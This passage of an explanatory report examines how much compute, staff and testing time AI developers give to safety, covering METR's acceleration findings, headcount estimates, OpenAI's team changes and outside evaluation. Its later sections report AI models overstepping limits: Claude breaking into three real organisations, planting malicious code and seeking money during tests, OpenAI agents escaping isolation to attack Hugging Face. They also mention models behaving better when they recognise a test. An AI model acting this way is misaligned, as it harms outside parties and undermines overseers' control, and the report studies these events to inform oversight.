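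Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and that METR's number is higher because it added newer internal models, which the public has never used. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

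METR's overall judgement allows a wider range than the statistical interval, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Infobae reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to the most dramatic evidence, informal polls on the company's chat system in which staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. It discounted the polls because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Members of METR's team disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

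METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, with a central estimate of around 80 percent that it called very uncertain. Safety's share of compute would not show this kind of change. For example, safety could have kept 6 percent of the research compute all year while the other 94 percent came to produce twice as much research.

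Whether safety work fell behind depends on how much AI speeds it up too. If safety and capabilities research both doubled in speed, the amount of safety research per step in capability would be unchanged, although people would have half the time to think between models. Suppose instead that capabilities advanced 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's figure, but safety research ran only 1.3 times as fast because more of it consists of human judgement. The 1.3 is invented, since METR measured only the capability side. In that case, safety research per step in capability would drop by about a third. To make up the difference with compute alone, Anthropic would have to raise the safety share from 6 to nearly 9 percent, assuming that 50 percent more compute yields 50 percent more research. The twofold share of agents in safety compute is a small reason to hope that safety research sped up by more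 than 1.3 times.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. According to METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose that they rested partly on redacted material.

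Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the report. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

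McCandlish's argument is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for safety compute. A rival would gain little from learning how many chip-hours Anthropic gave to interpretability in July, and the company has already published the percentage.

NDTV reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff did not expect the conclusion they reached, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. METR's finding deserves more trust than a company's statement about itself, but readers cannot yet verify much of it independently.

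### What one week can show

By Anthropic's rough estimate in July, safety work as the company defines it used closer to 5% than to 20% of its research compute. A single week's estimate can't show whether that share is growing or shrinking, or whether the week was typical.

The choice of week may have affected the estimate. METR learned of three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So a large run may have been under way between July 13 and 20, or may just have finished. Suppose such a run takes 40 of every 100 units of research compute and safety takes 6. If those 40 units go to serving customers when the run ends, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though safety work gets no more compute than before.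 Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its week to raise the share, and a week without a large run would have produced a higher one, but measuring on a fixed schedule would remove the doubt.

Anthropic has promised to publish such measurements regularly. On October 25, EconoTimes was still presenting the July week as the company's estimate. A second measurement using the same rules would be more useful than further detail about the first, because classification errors repeated in each measurement distort a trend very little.

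METR's November assessment was designed to measure how fast Anthropic's capabilities were growing, how much AI contributed and whether any bottleneck was limiting that growth, and it did not test the 6 percent figure. A better prospect for testing it is the plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic says these evaluators will monitor key metrics "such as the ones in this piece". With that access, an evaluator could sample jobs, label them without seeing the company's labels and compare the totals.

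An earlier review shows why this would be useful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written about itself in February and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research, which six months later METR judged to be happening. This does not show that the compute estimate is wrong. Counting chip-hours is more reliable than surveying staff, but sorting them into safety and capability requires the same sort of judgement that went wrong in the February report.

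OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and published OpenAI's own results. Perplexity tracks how strong a model is after the first stage of training. It does not measure what a developer devotes to safety, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent. The proposal did prompt an objection to relying on compute alone, which also applies to Anthropic's measure. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking in a personal capacity. Tenobrus thought perplexity a better guide to pace than compute alone, since much of the acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

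A more fundamental disagreement is whether any share of compute would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He thinks Anthropic's prospects are good if the problems of AI safety are hard but solvable with its present methods, and poor if they are well beyond those methods. Someone who thinks the present methods can work has good reason to ask whether 6 percent should be 12. Someone who thinks they can't would expect doubling the share to produce mostly more of the wrong research, and would see slower capability work as the only thing that could help. Amodei's call for a slowdown moves partway towards the second view, but he made it while METR was still collecting the data that showed his company speeding up.

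### The estimate and the three tests

The first test of strategic work is a budget fixed in advance, and the July estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic set one. Anthropic measured how much compute safety work had used, which could have been a guaranteed 6 percent or whatever was left after the training runs. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company told investors that it assesses compute as a total and not by individual workload, which suggests there was no guarantee. Regular measurements would help. If the safety share held up throughout a big training run, that would be good evidence that it was protected, even without a formal rule.

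Anthropic does better on access to strong models and senior staff. Agents direct a larger share of its safety compute than of its capability compute, so safety researchers at least have access to them. This doesn't show whether they get the newest internal models as early as their colleagues do, which matters given the gains staff report from those models. According to NDTV, McCandlish is both a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, so someone senior is in charge. Superalignment also had a senior leader, Sutskever, until he stopped coming to work.

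A percentage of compute doesn't show whether safety work meets the last test, the power to change a training or release decision. METR's findings may soon provide evidence on that. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on what precautions a more dangerous model requires, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Based on her reading of the policy and the report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy and what new safety and security steps it is taking. If the company agrees with Cotra and delays or restricts a model as a result, a safety finding will have changed a decision at some cost to the business.

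## How many people work on safety at each developer

When a Bloomberg columnist asked the leading AI developers how many of their staff work on safety, they declined to say, though Anthropic has estimated how much of its compute goes to safety work. Most of the available staff counts come from outsiders, who used LinkedIn profiles, job adverts, the titles of papers and, in one case, a former employee's knowledge of his colleagues.

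### A count from public profiles

Parmy Olson's March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* gives the broadest count. After the developers turned her down, Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It estimated that the four companies employed more than 11,000 people, so the safety share was about 3.4 percent.

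Olson's column gives a figure for only one company, Anthropic, at 119 people. The other 254 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, but Olson does not say how many worked at each.

Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting people who align models with human values, keep them secure or try to stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. The count therefore combines research, evaluation and monitoring with some security work. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for finding flaws. Bug bounty participants are not among the 11,000 employees, so including them overstates the share of staff who work on safety.

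Other errors lower the estimates. Many engineers at these companies have vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and Glass.ai could count them only if something else online tied them to safety. Olson accepts that the search probably missed people at every company. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her the estimates were too low, but none offered a different number. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of every key team.

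Even if the companies are right, the safety share could still be small. If Glass.ai missed half the safety staff, the true share is just under 7 percent. To reach 10 percent, it would have to have missed two thirds of them. The share depends more on which employees are counted in the total. The 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If only a fifth of the 11,000 were researchers, the 373 safety staff would equal 17 percent of the research staff.

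The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asked roughly how many full-time technical staff were on each team that focuses mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+".

### Job adverts and publications

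Job adverts show who a company wants to hire next. Epoch AI's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analyses the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17 to 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Part of the growth came from openings for engineers who help customers use the models. Research roles of all kinds made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

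Denain and Hutcheson don't separate safety roles from other research, but their figures imply that OpenAI had at most roughly 50 openings for safety research. The company had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which they put at 3 percent of the total. That implies about 700 openings, of which roughly 50 were in research and 200 in sales. The research figure might not include safety jobs in product or policy teams.

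Hiring in this pattern lowers the safety share of all staff even if nobody leaves a safety team. The invented developer has 5,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, 150 of whom work on safety. If it hires another 1,000 people, 12 percent of them researchers, and puts the same 15 percent of its new researchers on safety, it gains 18 safety researchers, but their share of all staff falls from 3 to 2.8 percent. A falling share of headcount may therefore reflect growth in sales and other non-research staff more than a change in safety staffing.

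Job adverts are also a poor guide to the number of people hired. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing for a research engineer might produce one hire, ten or none. Research jobs may go more often to people the team already knows, in which case adverts would understate research hiring.

Counting publications gives a different result. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers. Gemini Flash, a Google model, read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then sorted the titles into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's titles over time.

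The share of safety work fell markedly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, the reverse of what the companies' reputations would suggest. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as "the safety company" comes mostly from what it published around 2023.

The safety share of a developer's publications can overstate the safety share of its research. Developers rarely publish the methods that make their best models stronger, because competitors would copy them, but they lose little by publishing most safety research. Suppose a company completes 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety makes up 10 percent of its research but 40 percent of its publications. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only 6 of the others, the safety share of its publications rises to 57 percent,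 though its research hasn't changed. OpenAI's rising curve could therefore come from more safety research, more secrecy about its other research, or both. More secrecy is a plausible explanation, since Olson cites a Stanford University study suggesting that AI companies have become more opaque.

Anthropic's falling curve has similar problems. Its alignment researchers publish some work only on their own website, so a count based on the company's main research page misses it. The author also suggests that the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have started writing more. Google DeepMind's total includes a lot of applied and scientific work that has little to do with large language models. The author says the biggest fault of the analysis is that it counts a long paper and a short blog post equally.

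### OpenAI's safety teams after mid-2024

The only count that follows a company's safety staff over time comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He said in August 2024, in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and about 16 were left. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". He thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI but not ready for it, and said that researchers who wanted to publish work on AGI's risks felt a chilling effect.

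Kokotajlo had resigned in April, so for the later months he presumably relied on friends still at OpenAI. But Goldman names ten of those who left, including both leaders of the Superalignment team, researcher Collin Burns and cofounder John Schulman, and OpenAI's reply did not dispute the numbers. The count covers only people concerned with future systems. Kokotajlo's 16 and Glass.ai's 373 measure very different groups, so together they don't show a trend.

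Some of the people who left OpenAI continued the same work elsewhere. Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman and Jan Leike joined Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims only to build safe AI. The number of people working on safety across the industry therefore fell by less than OpenAI's figures suggest.

In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned as head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and the company broke it up. The group studying AI's economic effects moved to OpenAI's chief economist, and the remaining staff joined other teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. At about the same time, OpenAI set up a small team called Mission Alignment under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded that team after 16 months, in February 2026, and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into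 research again* (2026). Gizmodo reported that he resigned in July.

The largest change came that same month, when OpenAI put all its safety teams under one person. Its safety researchers had previously worked under two, named in the company's answer to the Future of Life Institute as Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, and Mia Glaese, head of alignment. The answer listed eight subteams and projects between them, on subjects such as interpretability, dangerous capabilities and the automation of alignment research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, then told staff that all the safety teams would report to Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, replaced him on an interim basis and reports to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

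Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left OpenAI in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year in the job, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). OpenAI has since also split up its preparedness team, the first subteam on the list it gave the Future of Life Institute.

These events don't show whether OpenAI has more or fewer safety staff than in 2024. News outlets report the exit of a department head but not the arrival of five junior researchers, and OpenAI told Olson in March that its safety teams were large and growing. The departures do show that the work has had little continuity. A researcher who joined Superalignment in 2023 and stayed at OpenAI could have seen that team, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and the preparedness team all disappear within about three years. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both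 ended within days of losing their leaders, which suggests that their standing in the company depended on those leaders.

Some safety work has also moved outside OpenAI's headcount. Cofounder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company, as head of AI resilience. The foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, with resilience as one of its core areas. That budget includes independent testing and basic safety research, so it could pay for much work that would not appear in a count of OpenAI's employees.

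### Spread across teams or kept apart

Chen justified the July merger in a message to staff, writing that models now come out more quickly, so OpenAI has "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He said publicly that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can object to a bad training objective on the day someone proposes it, when changing it may take an afternoon. A separate team that first sees the finished model a few weeks before launch can find the same flaw, but fixing it then may mean repeating part of the training. A shorter release cycle gives a separate team less time. Embedded staff also know things that outsiders would have to ask about, such as which tests the model failed early on and what the engineers did to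 make it pass.

Critics reply that a safety team inside the research department has less independence and less power to delay or block a product, because research leaders want to finish models. If a research leader also supervises the safety staff, a safety researcher who thinks a model should wait must first persuade a manager who will have to explain the delay. That manager also decides on promotions and, during busy periods, whether the researcher should drop the safety work to help with the launch.

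OpenAI's history offers evidence for both sides. Superalignment was a separate team, but managers still turned down its requests for compute. A separate team without a budget or a veto can be as weak as an embedded one. Glaese came from alignment, so the July merger put safety under research but also gave a safety leader a larger role in research. Her power depends on what happens when she disagrees with Chen, which the organisation chart doesn't show.

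OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove that power. As long as leaders keep it, moving safety staff between departments changes how early and how often leaders hear about a problem, but they still have the formal power to make the final decision.

The two arguments seem to apply to different kinds of work, which a developer could organise differently. Building safeguards into a model goes better when the people doing it sit with the engineers, but whether the finished model is safe to release is better judged by someone who doesn't report to the person who wants to release it. The dispute over OpenAI is mostly about judging whether models are safe to release.

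Spreading safety staff out also makes them harder to count. Anthropic may have been describing a good way to work when it told Olson that safety was "not siloed into one function", but any company could say the same, and an outsider couldn't check it. It would help if developers added up the hours spent on safety across all their teams. Ten engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safety would then count as two full-time people. Under the Future of Life Institute's survey instructions, companies count each person once, by main team, so none of the ten would count as safety staff.

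### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

Google DeepMind has a head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Fortune 2026), and a spokeswoman told Olson that an "extensive team" across the company contributes to safety. Olson puts the company's workforce at about 4,000, so even if all 254 people Glass.ai found outside Anthropic had worked there, they would have made up only 6 percent of it. Google DeepMind's share is hard to compare with OpenAI's because the salespeople who sell its models work for Google and don't count as DeepMind staff. According to the publication count, safety researchers at Google DeepMind reported more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish, though this is hearsay from the author's acquaintances.

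Olson's count did not include Meta. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it had an AI security team and a team for preparedness, alignment and red teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. It did not say how many people work on either team.

Limited evidence suggests that xAI has no meaningful safety team. A former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The source was anonymous and may hold a grudge, but the Future of Life Institute's review, which also used other evidence, found no sign of a meaningful safety team either. xAI did not answer Olson and, for the first time since the Index began, did not return the survey. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reported that more than 50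 researchers and engineers left after SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but that figure covers staff building xAI's Grok models in general, not safety staff specifically.

Z.ai's "10+" refers to its Safety Center, which works on the safety of current products, for instance by preventing users from bypassing a model's restrictions through prompts. The survey asked companies to distinguish this work from research on future risks, and Z.ai listed only work on current products. Alibaba Cloud splits safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute, and gave no staff numbers.

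Anthropic, which has the largest reported safety staff, has also had departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes his two-page resignation letter, in which he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

### Staff numbers and safety grades

More safety staff should in principle lead to safer models. One place to look for this effect is the AI Safety Index, the best-known comparison of developers. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall grade.

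| Developer | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | What outsiders know of its safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 119, by Glass.ai's count; the company says more |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Teams named, no number |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | "Extensive team", no number |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Teams named, no number |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | 10 or more technical staff, by its own account |
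| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Two teams, no number |
| xAI | F (0.65) | No sign of a meaningful team |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Did not answer the survey |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Did not answer the survey |

Two staff numbers, one of them disputed, are far too few to establish a correlation, although the order is roughly what one would expect if staff mattered, with Anthropic first and xAI near the bottom. The top three are also rich companies at the front of the field, able to pay for safety researchers and for people to write the policies that the experts read. Staff and grades are also linked partly because one of the indicators is how much technical safety research a company publishes. A company with more safety researchers would get a better grade on it even if their research made no model safer.

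Grades in single areas fit the staffing pattern less well. For safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for handling dangerous models, xAI received a D and Z.ai a D-. Z.ai has a safety team and xAI apparently has little or no safety staff, but only xAI had published a framework. In Current Harms, the area closest to how models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C- and Meta a D-. This comparison is also hard to interpret because the area covers privacy, past incidents and military use, any of which could have lowered Meta's grade.

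Only four of the 37 indicators are results from safety tests on models. Most of the others concern what companies have written, promised or disclosed. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence. Companies that disclose little therefore lose marks whatever they do in private. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit how it develops models, which users can download and modify. That objection has some force, though Mistral also ignored repeated requests to fill in the survey.

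The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims, has to assume official reports are truthful, and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions its business readers that the index's scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

Even accurate grades for safety practices would not rank models by danger, because the models differ so much in what they can do. The institute says Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. A company with such a model needs far better precautions than one whose models can't do anything similar. Anthropic could deserve the best grade of the nine and still have built the model that would do the most damage if its precautions failed.

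Headcount has a similar weakness. Olson complains that one person was the main author of the long document that sets out how Claude should behave. She also notes that a core team of roughly a dozen did most of the DeepMind protein research that led to a Nobel Prize. The second example weakens her complaint, since a few people with good ideas and the right tools can achieve more than a large department. Having safety staff also doesn't ensure that a developer keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have safety teams, but according to the institute, all four have weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

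Following one developer over several years would be a better way to look for an effect. This would require staff numbers on fixed dates, a consistent definition of a safety job, and results from the same outside tests on each new model. OpenAI's July merger would be a useful case because the Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, five weeks before the merger. If Chen is right, the company's later models should have fewer serious flaws when they reach outside testers than its earlier models did.

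## Testing before release by in-house staff and outside evaluators

OpenAI's safety staff may be seeing new models earlier since the July merger, but the flaws they find still depend on how much time they have to test. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had days for work that had once taken months. Outsiders also do some of the testing. At Anthropic in 2026, a misunderstanding about a test environment run by another organisation allowed Claude to break into the systems of three real organisations. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, though on very different terms.

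### What an evaluation uses up

An evaluation of dangerous abilities needs people to design it, compute to run it, access to the model before launch and enough time left to act on the results. The amount of each varies a lot between evaluations. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes a study of whether GPT-4 made it easier to find information about creating biological threats. OpenAI recruited biology experts and students, then randomly assigned half of them to use only sources such as the internet and the other half to use the same sources plus GPT-4. Outside biosecurity specialists helped design the tasks. GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage. A study like this needs little compute because most of the work is finding participants, supervising them and grading their answers.

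Other tests need far more chips. Suppose a developer has 150 hacking tasks and runs each one ten times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. With enough chips, all 1,500 runs can finish overnight. A person then reads one run in five to see whether the model solved the task, cheated or gave up. At 20 minutes per run, the reading takes 100 hours, and buying more chips doesn't shorten it. Another model can read the runs first, but then someone has to check that model's assessments.

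Testers also fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further) on specialist material such as biology texts, then test that copy to find out what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. This takes chips, suitable data and a person who knows the subject.

Finally, testers need the model while the developer can still change it. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so early testers get a saved intermediate version, called a checkpoint. This gives them more time, but their results may not hold for the version that customers use.

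### From months to days

Eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. They also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week. A current tester told the newspaper that this was a time to be more cautious, not less.

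GPT-4's testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to a source Windows Central cites. Testers with less than a week would have needed a much faster way to find them.

The Financial Times' sources also objected to how OpenAI tested. The Decoder reports that a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints rather than the finished model. Fine-tuning was another weak point, as OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o but gave none for newer models.

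OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It added that no standard requires fine-tuning tests and that it follows best practice. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. In these replies, OpenAI defended the shorter schedule and did not dispute it.

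The point about checkpoints has some support. OpenAI wrote in response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. That would answer the objection if the assessors had enough time with the final version to repeat their important tests.

Automation is a weaker defence, because it speeds up running tests more than judging the results. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. The investigators had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered "significantly worse"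 than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An incident involving many agents is harder to analyse than a standard test. But the investigators had better AI tools than OpenAI's testers had in April 2025, so I doubt automation had made up for most of the lost months by then.

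Publication dates only partly show how long testers have had with recent models. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. METR must have had access beforehand, but the date doesn't show whether it had days or weeks.

The list of assessments on METR's website shows a change in how it spends its time. METR published nine reports on particular models in 2025 and two in 2026 up to late September. Over the same periods, its reviews of developers' methods, risk reports, monitoring and incidents rose from two to five. One of the five, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covers whole companies. The participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable on a schedule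 not tied to product launches. Evaluators therefore avoid the rush before a launch, but their findings may come after a model is already in use.

### Who does the testing and who pays for it

Most developers combine their own tests with outside ones. OpenAI says outside assessments supplement the evaluations its staff run under its Preparedness Framework. For GPT-5, it arranged for outside teams to use their own methods to test the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

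Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, argued for outside testing at a 2024 workshop, objecting that otherwise "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024). OpenAI gave a more practical reason in 2024, when it told the US standards agency that no single organisation can easily hire world-class experts in every subject relevant to AI safety.

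Government institutes bring expertise of this kind at public expense. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two unknown security flaws that year in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The team first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, and a team with only a few days might well have stopped there. But people who knew both conventional computer security and AI agents kept working and built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

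METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts model access and free tokens, the units by which AI companies bill for use. A fee would give METR a reason to please the developer. Free tokens give it a weaker one, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to supply them next time. METR avoids the problem entirely only when it can get a model without the developer's help. It produced three of its nine model reports in 2025 without any company's involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

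Commercial testing firms depend on clients for income. OpenAI's 2025 survey answer lists one of them, the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), among the testers of its models. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that organisations have an incentive to grade leniently when paid by the developers they check, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. He would instead require developers to carry insurance. An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate assessment.

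Contractors are the least visible outside group. Some write prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a model, while others grade the answers, and developers use the results both to test models and to train them. Scale AI, which supplies this kind of data, announced in its 2023 post *Building Trust in AI* that OpenAI was already using its testing service to look for weaknesses. It also described itself as a data partner of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. A supplier that helps build models as well as test them is not a very independent tester. Using such suppliers also makes safety spending harder to measure, since a developer's data budget may not separate safety data from the rest.

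METR's dealings with Anthropic suggest that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. In May 2026 METR publicly found that Anthropic's February risk report did not support its conclusion. In October Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. But this is only one case, METR is unusually well known, and Anthropic advertises its caution. A small firm with one large client might feel less free to criticize that client.

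### The breaches during Anthropic's tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of its hacking ability. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but the test environment, which a third party ran, was connected to the outside world. Anthropic had also removed some, but not all, of the models' guardrails. According to the Center for AI Safety, one of the models placed malicious code in a software repository and tried to access money without authorisation.

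The earliest of the three breaches dates from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic discovered all three when it reviewed its cybersecurity evaluations after the Hugging Face incident in July, a failure at a competitor. Without that incident, Anthropic might have taken longer to find them.

Part of the testing was therefore outsourced, but it is less clear who made the mistake. Anthropic called the cause a misunderstanding. The third party may have connected an environment it had agreed to isolate, or Anthropic may have counted on isolation that nobody had promised. Transformer doesn't name the third party or establish which of these happened.

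Neither Transformer nor the Center for AI Safety links the breaches to a shortage of staff. Divided responsibility is a better-supported explanation, because one organisation wrote Claude's instructions and another ran the network. Before the first run, either could have tried to reach an outside website from the test environment, which would have taken minutes. When two organisations share a test, each can easily assume that the other has made such a check. The same assumption could explain the three months of silence, since someone who believed the environment was sealed might have read the records of an attack on a real company as a successful exercise.

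Keeping the tests in-house doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's models were in internal testing when they broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, and the company took several days to notice. OpenAI needed stronger isolation, while Anthropic first needed to check whether its tests were isolated at all. For an outsourced test, the contract could name one person to confirm the isolation before each run, one to read the records during the test and one who can stop it. These jobs need few people, but they must be explicitly assigned.

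### Why outsiders want to work inside

A company can give even excellent evaluators too little access. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final checkpoint misses several kinds of risk.

A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. An outside evaluator who receives the finished model weeks before launch is too late to catch this. Many risks also depend on the precautions around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs, and an evaluator can't learn this by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as an employee.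 It has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work itself, but the 2026 incidents support its first two points, since they happened during internal testing and no check on a finished model could have prevented them.

Dario Amodei promised access of this kind at Anthropic in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in response.

### How far the promises have been kept

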